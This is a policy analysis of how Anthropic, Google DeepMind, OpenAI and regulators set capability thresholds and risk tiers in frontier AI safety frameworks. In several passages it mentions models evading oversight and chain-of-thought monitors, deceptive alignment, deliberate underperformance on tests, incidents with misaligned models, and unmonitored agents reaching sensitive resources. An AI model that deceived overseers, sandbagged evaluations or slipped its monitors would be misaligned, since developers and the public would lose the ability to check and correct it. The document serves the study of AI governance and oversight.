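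For AI research, Anthropic removed AI R&D-4 and kept a single threshold close to the old AI R&D-5. This merged the level between the two thresholds with the one below it. No model was at the middle level, so no designations changed. But the merge removed an early warning, and GovAI points out that Anthropic also dropped its commitment to write a case for the safety of models at AI R&D-4. Anthropic partly replaces that commitment in the new sabotage category, where it promises to describe its models' capabilities, behaviour and monitoring.

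AI Safety Levels remain in an appendix, and Anthropic still uses the term, as in "ASL-3", for the safeguards on its existing models. It no longer lists the controls for future levels, which it now considers "overly rigid". Instead it describes the argument a developer should be able to make and which attackers that argument should cover. Anthropic had planned ASL-4 since 2023 but never fully defined it.

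### A threshold that kept changing

Anthropic has revised version 3.0 four times, and two of those revisions rewrote the remaining AI research threshold.

| Version | When a model or company crosses the AI research threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | AI R&D-4: the model can do a junior researcher's whole job. AI R&D-5: it can fit two years of progress into one |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | The model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
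| 3.1 (April 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI has made progress twice as fast as it would otherwise be |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much |

Readers of version 3.0 had asked whether Anthropic meant doubling the pace of progress or doubling its researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) explains that it meant progress, which is the more demanding condition because doubling research effort does not necessarily double the pace of results. In its example, effective compute normally grows ninefold each year, because computation triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

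To see the effect of the July change, suppose in the same example that chips become scarce, so that progress without AI's help would slow from 9-fold a year to 3-fold. Anthropic's models then do so much of the research that progress returns to 9-fold. A 9-fold gain is two successive 3-fold gains, so AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been. Under version 3.1, Anthropic would arguably have crossed the threshold. It would not have crossed it under version 3.4, which also requires progress to reach 81-fold a year.

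Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that the threshold is meant to catch the start of rapid self-improvement. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the existing trend may continue. That is a fair reason, but the new definition can leave a company below the threshold even when its models already do most of its research. Anthropic admits in the same document that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

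It is also odd to rate a model by the pace of progress. That pace depends on a company's chips, staff and older models as well as its newest one, and the company can measure it only over a long period. Two models released a month apart could differ greatly in research ability without either visibly changing the trend. The alternative condition, replacing the whole research staff, describes what models can do, but it is so far above AI R&D-4 that it is unlikely to distinguish between models for some time.

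Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel weapons in May, in version 3.3. To meet the old threshold, a model had to give significant help towards a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Now it has to replace the scarce experts who are the main obstacle to developing novel weapons, so that a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs wouldn't need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. This ability is more specific and probably harder to reach, but the potential damage now need only be comparable to COVID-19, so it isn't clear whether the threshold went up or down overall.

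The other revisions mostly concern oversight. In April the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 lets a report describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and requires Anthropic to say in general terms when it has removed material from the public version. Version 3.4 appears to be the latest as of early December 2026.

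### What a Risk Report can show

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. Anthropic must state whether it thinks it has crossed a threshold, how much risk remains after safeguards, and why the benefits justify that risk. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must explain how that model changes the analysis.

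Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August describes the situation on 15 July, when the company's most capable models were Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it calls Model 2. The section on misalignment bases its argument on eight claims, including that the models probably can't do much harm in secret, that widespread and severe misalignment would probably have been detected, and that existing controls would probably limit the damage. The section also lists ways the argument could fail, for instance if models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

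The report still gives ratings that resemble levels. A post on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), compares them with the ratings from February. The rating for misalignment risk rose from "very low" to "low". Automated research stayed at "low", but the blogger thought Anthropic seemed less sure of this because its best tests had become too easy for the models. The rating for known chemical and biological weapons also worsened, after Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests. The gap had existed for eleven months before Anthropic noticed it.

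No capability level could have revealed that gap, because the models had the same abilities whether or not the classifiers worked, and their safeguards were called "ASL-3" throughout. A Risk Report is better suited to revealing such failures because it has to describe how well protections work in practice. This matters more now that Anthropic releases the same model under two sets of safeguards. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several other disclosures, including a run in which Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour and a case in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources.

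A Risk Report is less useful for comparing models. Each rating covers everything Anthropic was running on a certain date, so it doesn't distinguish Mythos 5 from Model 2 or from a small, cheap model. The rating also combines capability with protection, so it may stay the same when a more capable model arrives together with better monitoring. A reader who wants to know how fast the models are improving has to search 186 pages for the answer.

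### Would the report have detected a higher risk?

METR has reviewed much of this work section by section, and has mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while doubting the evidence for them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the August report's conclusion that the risk from misalignment was probably low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

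Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. This is the most serious problem with replacing levels with Risk Reports. A rating of "low" is informative only if the company would have given a different rating if the danger had been greater. Otherwise, the rating distinguishes between more and less dangerous models no better than a scale on which every model is High.

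The reviewers relied mostly on the models' limited capabilities. That reason becomes weaker with every new model, and then the argument has to rest on monitoring and alignment, which METR found less convincing. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the published report made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

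METR has had similar doubts about how the reports treat automated research. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the argument did not adequately support this conclusion. For the August report, METR had much better access, including to extensive non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

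The ambiguity that troubled Anthropic in its levels remained after it began writing reports. Even outside experts with access to private data could only say it was plausible that a model had crossed a threshold. But the reports did improve the discussion, because METR could say which part of the argument it rejected and why. If Anthropic had only designated a model "below AI R&D-4", METR would have had little to examine.

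Reports could become easier to check if companies wrote them to a common standard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims that outsiders can clearly verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Levels have an advantage here, at least in principle, because a claim like "this model can do a junior researcher's job" is easier to disprove than "the risk is low", which is compatible with almost any single piece of evidence.

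A company can use a designation to tell outsiders roughly what a model can do, and a report to explain how sure the company is and how well the safeguards work. Anthropic's current rules allow both, but its thresholds are now so high, or so hard to measure, that outsiders learn little from the designations.

### The dropped commitment to pause

The most controversial change in version 3.0 was the removal of the language behind Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. This change had little to do with how well thresholds sort models. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the move away from implied unilateral pauses the biggest change in the new version, according to GovAI.

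Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who scrutinises AI companies, included the change in a list of complaints about Anthropic in October 2026. He said the new version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He argued more broadly that Anthropic can push other companies towards safer practices far more effectively if it stays at the frontier. He also listed decisions that had cost the company money, such as its strict biological safeguards.

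The old commitment was weaker than many people thought. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguard requirements if a competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to act. Some critics complained that the company had let people believe the commitment was binding, and GovAI agrees that Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

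Still, the choice of default matters. Under the old rules, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and needed a public excuse to weaken them. Now it starts from weaker ones and promises to delay development only in certain cases, for example when it has a clear lead or when all of its serious competitors have strong safety measures. Both conditions depend on what Anthropic believes about other companies, and outsiders will find those beliefs hard to check.

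GovAI at first reacted badly to the revision but later viewed it more favourably. It had never thought a pause was likely, and it preferred an honest account of what Anthropic would do to a promise the company would not keep. It also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguards. It still worried that Anthropic assesses its own work, that other developers may copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that if Anthropic reported unacceptable risk, this would attract much less attention than a pause.

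I think that last worry accurately describes how the public reacts, but the comparison holds only if Anthropic would have declared the threshold crossed.

Under the old rules, Anthropic had strong reasons not to. Since then, it has slowed some work even though no threshold required it to. Cotra notes that Anthropic, like OpenAI, reported slowing its reinforcement learning in 2026 after a series of incidents with misaligned models. Outsiders could not have predicted that decision from any model's designation.

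## Why did Google DeepMind add a level below its critical ones?

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced a new kind of level in April 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had both removed levels. Its two Tracked Capability Levels cover dangers that are significant but not severe, and Google said they would help it spot less extreme risks sooner. If a model reaches a tracked level, Google must assess the remaining risk and approve the model before releasing it, whereas the lower levels that OpenAI had dropped a year earlier were removed because they triggered no action. By late August, even the most capable models in Google's Gemini family were still below both tracked levels, so the levels had not distinguished between any models.

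### Critical levels and the alerts below them

Google built its framework around Critical Capability Levels. Each one describes the smallest set of abilities that could lead to severe harm if a model had no safeguards.

Google DeepMind finds that point by working backwards from the harm. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes this process for cyberattacks. Staff studied at least ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and split each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal. Experts then estimated what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could take over. Google uses these estimates to judge how much cheaper a model would make such an attack.

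Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level because a model could cross the critical level between rounds of tests. Suppose a critical level corresponds to a score of 80, the best model gains 5 points a month, and Google tests every three months. The best model gains 15 points between tests, so the alert has to be at 65 or lower. If progress speeds up to 10 points a month, Google has to lower the alert to 50, or keep it at 65 and test every six weeks.

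When a model reaches an alert, staff work out how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draw up a response plan. Most plans involve stronger safeguards. Version 3.1 of the framework also lets Google change the alert if the model is still far from the critical level and the risks are acceptable. This makes sense if the original alert was too low, but an outsider who reads that a new model is below the alert may not know that the alert has changed.

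Alerts and tracked levels are both below critical levels, but an alert depends on how soon a model might become severely dangerous, while a tracked level depends on how much harm a model could already do. If progress were fast enough, a model could trigger an alert before it could do even moderate harm.

Google also takes precautions when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL). It designates the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and adds safeguards to match.

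### Seven levels in every version

Google has published four versions of its framework, and each contains seven levels. Most of the levels have changed, as the table shows.

| Risk category | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Two biological levels: helping amateurs and helping experts | Merged into one level, which also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Redefined in terms of expected harm | Tracked level added below the critical one |
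| Cybersecurity | Two levels: automating attacks and helping attackers | Second level renamed "uplift" | Automation level removed, uplift redefined | No change to the level |
| Manipulation | None | None | One exploratory level added | No change to the level |
| AI research | Levels 1 and 2 | Redefined as "uplift" and "autonomy" | Renamed "acceleration" and "automation" | No change to the levels |
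| Autonomy and misalignment | One autonomy level | Autonomy removed, two "instrumental reasoning" levels added | Both kept as illustrations | First became a tracked level, second removed |

In version 2.0 of its framework, Google started to recommend a security level for each critical level (Google DeepMind, 2025). That version also covered deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists deceptive alignment and misuse as the two kinds of danger in the document.

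Google DeepMind added a level for manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm is likely to result. Google DeepMind called the level exploratory and warned that it might change substantially.

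The acceleration level for AI research has the same drawback as Anthropic's threshold. A model reaches it only if it "has been used" to make AI progress substantially faster, so Google cannot be sure that a model qualifies until the acceleration has happened. However, Google's own experience is useful evidence of what its models can do in this category, because it does not expect any other group to work significantly harder than it does at using AI for AI research. In biology, by contrast, attackers may work harder than Google's testers to get dangerous advice out of a model.

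### A stronger model with a lower label

In August 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that spends longer reasoning before it answers. The model reached the alert for weapons, and Google could not at first rule out that it had also reached the critical level. After further analysis, Google concluded that it had not.

Gemini 3 Pro followed in November and did not reach the alert threshold, although its biology scores were no worse than Deep Think's. It did better on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology, especially on those about cloning DNA. Google found no statistically significant change on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

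The label fell because Google had changed the scale in between. In version 3.0, Google began to assess how much additional harm a model might cause in the real world, after previously concentrating on the model's capability in isolation. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous treatment.

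Google had reasonable evidence that Gemini 3 Pro would not help much with a real attack. Its experts compared the model's answers with what an attacker could find on the web, and found that it mainly saved time. Outside testers agreed that it could save time for people with technical training, but found it of little use to less trained people, and sometimes a hindrance. Google also considered early results from a laboratory trial in which Panoplia Laboratories compared novices using AI with novices using only the internet. The trial tested an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it is weaker evidence about Gemini 3 Pro.

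The new scale may be a better guide to danger, but the two labels together make the newer model look less capable in biology than the older one, and nothing in the test scores supports that.

The change probably also made the labels less informative. On the old scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the weapons alert, Deep Think had reached it, and Gemini 3 Pro presumably would have too. On the new scale, all three would presumably be below the alert, so the labels would no longer distinguish between them in this category. The change had little effect on safeguards, because Google kept its weapons protections in place for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution.

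When Google defined the critical level in terms of severe harm, it also left less severe attacks without a level of their own. Seven months later, it added a tracked level for those attacks. Google does not connect the two changes, but this gap is the most plausible explanation for the timing.

### What the tracked levels describe

The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the tracked levels and a higher security standard as the two main changes in the April update. The next table compares each tracked level with the critical levels in the same category.

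| Risk category | Tracked level | Critical levels |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources in Google's reference scenarios, creating a "material risk" of attacks with significant but not severe harm | Helps the same people in the same kind of scenarios, resulting in additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| AI research and misalignment | Understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control" | Acceleration: has been used to speed up AI progress substantially. Automation: can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

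The two weapons levels involve the same attackers and differ only in how bad the harm would be. Google DeepMind does not say how many deaths or how much damage would count as significant or severe, but OpenAI gives rough figures for severe harm.

To see what Google has to judge, suppose severe harm begins at 1,000 deaths. One model raises the yearly chance of a chemical attack that kills 50 people from 1 percent to 5 percent, which adds two expected deaths a year. Another raises the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 100,000 people from 0.1 percent to 0.2 percent, which adds 100. The first model would reach only the tracked level and the second the critical one, although the second raised the probability of an attack far less.

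Tests of biology knowledge can't measure these probabilities. Google acknowledged in its report on Gemini 3 Pro that its estimates of harm were "highly uncertain" because historical data is scarce. Two equally knowledgeable models could therefore get different designations if staff made different assumptions about who would use them and how.

The tracked level for misalignment measures different abilities from the AI research levels, so it is not really a lower step on the same scale. A model might be good at hiding its actions from its overseers and mediocre at research, or the reverse. Google put misalignment and AI research in one category because a misaligned model has more opportunities to cause harm if it does much of a company's research.

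This level's wording is almost identical to that of the first instrumental reasoning level in version 3.0. Google had described that earlier level as an illustration and attached no rules to it. The update renamed the threshold and attached rules to it.

At the same time, Google removed the second instrumental reasoning level, which described models that could undermine human control even while monitors were reading their output, including written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's ability to control its written reasoning makes the removed level look more relevant than it did in April. Google's staff must still consider whether a model could get around its safeguards, but no level now marks the point at which monitoring stops working.

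### Do the tracked levels add any duties?

Reaching a tracked level triggers part of the process that applies at a critical level.

| Requirement | Tracked level | Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Develop and test safeguards against the specific danger | Yes | Yes |
| Assess the risk that remains with those safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Get internal approval before general release | Yes | Yes |
| Make a safety case, a detailed argument that severe risk is acceptably low | No | Yes |
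| Meet a recommended security level | None recommended | 2+ for misuse, 3 or 4 for AI research |
| Set an alert in advance | No | Yes |
| Share information with governments | No stated aim | Google aims to, if the danger to the public is material and unmitigated |

In the weapons category, the new level requires Google to check safeguards it was already using. Google had applied them to Gemini 3 Pro, which had not even reached the alert threshold, and Flynn and colleagues had written in 2025 that the company adds protections before models reach critical levels. Under version 3.0, any model below the critical level automatically counted as acceptable to release. A model between the tracked and critical levels now needs a risk assessment, and someone in the company has to approve the result.

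The change was larger for misalignment. Google previously said only that it might use an automated monitor to read a model's reasoning in high-stakes internal work. Now, once a model reaches the tracked level, Google must periodically assess the risk from both public releases and risky internal uses, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, Google must add safeguards such as monitoring.

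The same update changed which internal uses need a review. Version 3.0 required one before "large scale" internal use of a model that had reached a critical level for AI research. Version 3.1 requires one before "high-risk" internal use, whatever its scale. The new rule could cover a small team that gives a model access to critical systems, but it also lets Google use a model widely without a review if it considers the work harmless.

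Most of these duties concern procedure. Google must decide that the remaining risk is acceptable, but it sets no target for how often safeguards may fail. It can take into account that other companies offer similar models with weaker protections, and unlike OpenAI, it does not promise to disclose when it relies on this. It can also accept a model at the misalignment level if the model seems very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. That judgement depends on alignment tests, which a model skilled at evading oversight might fool.

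Google can also continue training a model that reaches a tracked level while it works on the other safeguards, as long as it is satisfied with the security of the model's weights.

Even so, Google's tracked levels lead to specific commitments, which was OpenAI's test for keeping a level. Google's critical level for weapons is probably closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical, since it concerns help for people with limited resources, not experts developing unprecedented weapons. In effect, both companies now sort models into three groups in this category, but OpenAI has an extra level above these two similar levels and Google has one below them.

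### A security level between two and three

Google, like Anthropic, refers to RAND's security levels in its recommendations. In version 3.0 it recommended Level 2 for the three misuse categories: weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. Version 3.1 raises this to "Security Level 2+", which Google defined itself.

Level 2+ starts from RAND's second level and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google's examples include background checks, a team dedicated to insider threats, and a round-the-clock search for intruders. They also include inspecting training data for tampering and hiring testers to imitate sophisticated hacking groups. Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction eleven months earlier, when it removed some insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security must stop.

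Google did not fully update its reasoning to match the stronger standard, Level 2+. It still argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be capable thieves, and places them below the third of RAND's five classes of attacker. That third class, cybercrime syndicates and insiders, is roughly the group Level 2+ is meant to stop. The stronger standard is easier to justify if a capable group might steal a model and then sell or leak it to less capable people.

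Level 2+ is also a recommendation with exceptions. Google can accept weaker security if it matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Because the recommendation applies only from the critical level upwards, a model at the tracked level for weapons has no recommended security level. Google says its actual security often exceeds what it recommends.

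### How Google has classified its Gemini models

None of the five models in the table reached a critical level. "Alert" means the model reached the alert threshold but not the critical level above it.

| Model | Framework version | Weapons | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | Below the alert | Alert |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 2.0 | Alert (critical level at first not ruled out) | Alert |
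| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 | Below the alert | Alert |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.0, then 3.1 | Below the tracked level | Alert |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.1 | Below the tracked level | Below the critical level |

In the other categories, Gemini 3 Pro was not close to reaching any level. Its total score on a set of AI research tasks was substantially below the alert threshold. It was better at manipulation than methods without generative AI, but not significantly better than earlier Gemini models. It solved only 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges.

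Google first assessed Gemini 3.1 Pro against only the critical levels. After adding the tracked levels, it assessed the model against those too, so readers can compare the model directly with its successors. On 26 August, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor Gemini 3.7 Flash, its most generally capable models at the time, had reached any tracked or critical level.

This also covers many smaller models, because Google often relies on its tests of a stronger model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* treats a translation model as safe on these measures because it is less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had not reached a critical level. The inference is sound as long as the strongest model is below every level. Once that model reaches a level, Google will have to test the weaker models to find out which have reached it too.

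Google's models were all below the tracked levels when Google introduced those levels, and they still were four months later. OpenAI's boundary between Low and Medium had stopped being useful because all of OpenAI's leading models had passed it. Both boundaries have an entropy of zero for the latest models, because the models all fall on one side of each, but Google's can still provide a warning when a model crosses it.

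A model's label also gives little information about its safeguards. Google kept protections against weapons and hacking on models that had not reached any level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card mentions that the company had recently strengthened its safeguards against severe dangers, but this did not change the model's label.

Readers also can't easily compare these labels with OpenAI's. In July 2026, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology, including the cheapest. A month later, Google rated its best models below even a level meant for attacks that cause less than severe harm. The Gemini models may have been less dangerous. But OpenAI gives its models the higher label when it lacks good evidence against doing so, while Google has been more willing to conclude from red-teaming and laboratory trials that high scores would not lead to severe harm.

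### The missing level in cybersecurity

Google's models had all received the same designation in cybersecurity, but not in weapons or misalignment. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all reached the alert threshold and stayed below the critical level, so their cybersecurity designations had an entropy of zero even when alerts count as a separate label. Google did not add a tracked level for cybersecurity. It said only that it might add more tracked levels as its understanding of the threats develops.

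A lower level might require better tests first. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of Google's main hacking test, but none of the 13 in the second version from start to finish. The first set was nearly too easy to show further improvement, and the second was too hard to show any. It would have been difficult to tell whether a model had reached a threshold between the two, although Google could have measured how far the model got in each of the harder challenges.

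In the meantime, the alert has partly served the purpose of a tracked level. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's own document, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert and Google kept its safeguards active. ConductAtlas adds that Google had given the model extra hacking tests because Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert. An alert can therefore change what Google does even when successive leading models all reach it.

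Google DeepMind's first Gemini 4 report, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), follows the same structure. It assesses Gemini 4 Argon against both tracked and critical levels for weapons and for loss of control, but only against the critical level for cybersecurity. Google found that some parts of AI research were becoming automated, but that people remained involved and the whole process had not sped up significantly. These findings suggest that Argon is below both critical levels for AI research, but they do not settle whether it reached the tracked level for misalignment, which depends on its stealth and awareness of its situation.

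On 28 October Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) called it the company's strongest model and advertised its "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" abilities. For cybersecurity, Google's framework still has no level between the alert that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached in 2025 and the critical level.

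## How do other developers and the law set the number of levels?

No law fixes the number of levels in a safety framework. The European Union's code of practice comes closest, because a developer that follows it must always have at least one level that its most capable model has not reached. California and New York let developers choose the number but require them to publish and justify important changes. Companies use anything from a single threshold to four named levels.

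### One level must stay empty

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to fulfil the safety and security duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary, so a developer can try to show compliance with the Act in some other way. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

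The code calls levels "systemic risk tiers". Developers must base them on what a model can do, make them measurable, and include "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached". If tiers don't suit a danger, a developer may use other criteria, unless it is one of the four dangers the code names: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

A developer must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. OpenAI planned forecasts of this kind in 2023.

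One threshold per danger satisfies the rule, as long as no model has crossed it. The code also doesn't stop a developer from merging its lower levels. If all of a company's models were in the second of three tiers, the scale would comply even though the labels had zero entropy, meaning they didn't distinguish between the models.

The EU's Code of Practice requires a developer to decide in advance which safeguards each tier calls for, but the developer may accept a model at any tier if the safeguards are good enough, and it can rewrite the tiers later. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* slightly overstates the rule when it says companies will have to decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable.

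### When a model reaches the top

The code has no separate rule for a model that reaches the highest tier, but the general rules imply what its developer must do. For example, a new model that scores 90 would reach the top level of the invented scale, which begins at 85 points.

The developer must decide whether the danger is acceptable with safeguards in place. It must allow a margin for tests that understate the model's abilities, for later improvements and for safeguards that fail. Reaching the top tier does not alone rule out a release. If the danger is not acceptable, the developer must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

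The developer also needs a new tier that the model has not reached. It might add one at 160 points, describe the safeguards that a model at that tier would need and estimate when it will build such a model. It must explain in a changelog how and why it changed the framework. It must also give the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these developers, unredacted access to the updated framework within five business days of the update's approval.

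An easier option would be to raise the top threshold from 85 to 95, which would put the new model back below it and satisfy the wording of the rule. But under the code, developers should interpret the rules in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce risk, and should justify how they use their tiers. A change made only to put the newest model below the threshold would be hard to defend on those grounds.

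Adding a tier at 160 restores the headroom, but the existing models, at 90, 110 and 150, would all share a level. If a level lasts about 11 months, as METR's time horizons suggested, a developer would need a new top tier about once a year. This fits the code's timetable fairly well, since developers must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think the framework has become inadequate.

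### Thirty days to explain a change

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their framework rules to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these developers to describe how they define thresholds for catastrophic risk, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds". The New York State Senate's bill text has the same phrase. Both states therefore allow several levels without requiring them, and neither requires a level to be empty.

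| | EU code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary, published July 2025 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 |
| Levels | Tiers for four named dangers, at least one of them unreached | Thresholds, with several tiers optional | Same as California |
| Regular review | At least every 12 months | At least once a year | At least once a year |
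| After a change | Changelog with reasons, and access for the AI Office within five business days | New framework and justification public within 30 days, if the change is material | Same as California |

The state laws require developers to publish more than the EU code does. In California, a developer must publish its framework, though it can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details. Under the code, the AI Office sees the full framework, but a developer has to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

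Under the California deadline, a developer could merge two levels, release a model under the new scale and publish its reasons up to a month after the change. It would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessment by the time of release, so readers might see the new labels before they learned why the old ones were removed. The section doesn't define a material change, so a company could argue that a merge is not material if every model keeps the same safeguards.

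The laws also don't require the reason to be a good one. OpenAI's brief explanation for dropping its Low and Medium levels would probably have been enough. But large developers are barred from making materially false or misleading statements about how they implement their frameworks, so such explanations carry some legal weight.

The fines are small relative to the developers' revenue. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any developer these rules cover. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. New York's law also creates an office that can add reporting or publication requirements, so the state could conceivably ask for test scores alongside the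 labels. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to another law firm, Davis Polk.

### OpenAI's framework for regulators

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework to show how it complies with the California law and the EU code. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and that the new document applies its relevant parts to specific legal duties.

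OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three numbered tiers, while its Preparedness Framework has two named levels, High and Critical. For weapons and cyberattacks, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the thresholds for those levels almost word for word, except that Tier 2 for cyberattacks refers specifically to help for small organisations.

Tier 1 is the name for the range that OpenAI created in 2025 when it merged Low and Medium. For weapons, the range runs from a model little better than a search engine to one that gives experts minor help. For cyberattacks, it runs from help equivalent to public sources to material help with known methods of attack. The new name adds no information about any model because the range's boundaries have barely changed.

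OpenAI's newer document sets a much lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework, which starts at thousands of deaths. Following the law, the newer document includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But OpenAI kept the old thresholds, so a model that helped an expert carry out a chemical attack that killed 60 people might be only at Tier 1, even though the document defines that harm as severe. Google DeepMind's tracked level for weapons fits dangers of that size more closely.

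In cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra reached the equivalent of Tier 3 in September, and the May version of the document has no higher tier. To follow the EU code for Astra, OpenAI would need to add one. The new tier would have to describe something worse than inventing and carrying out new attacks on well-defended targets, perhaps by specifying how many targets a model can attack at once or how quickly it can attack them.

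OpenAI promises to publish material changes to this framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. It will also present them to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for complying with the EU code.

### Manipulation and loss of control

The legal framework covers two dangers that the Preparedness Framework doesn't rate in the same way. One is harmful manipulation, which brings back part of the persuasion category that OpenAI removed in 2025. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and publishes no tiers for it. It thinks monitoring after release is a better defence against influence operations than testing models beforehand.

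The EU code requires tiers for four dangers, including manipulation. OpenAI's published document refers to "this risk tier" for manipulation without describing one. OpenAI may have defined some in private, since the document is only a summary of the framework it uses for the EU. The summary also doesn't forecast when models will reach the next tier, and it describes safeguards in general terms without listing them for each tier.

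OpenAI does publish three tiers for loss of control, based on both a model's skill at its work and its ability to deceive. A Tier 1 model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives only in narrow tests that prompt it to. A Tier 2 model can do roughly what an expert could do over a long project and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. A Tier 3 model is better than the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably show whether it is escaping human control.

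OpenAI has tiers for the point at which monitoring stops working, a point that Google DeepMind removed from its own scale a month earlier. OpenAI's tiers also cover some of the abilities that it only studies under its Preparedness Framework, such as deliberate underperformance on tests. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

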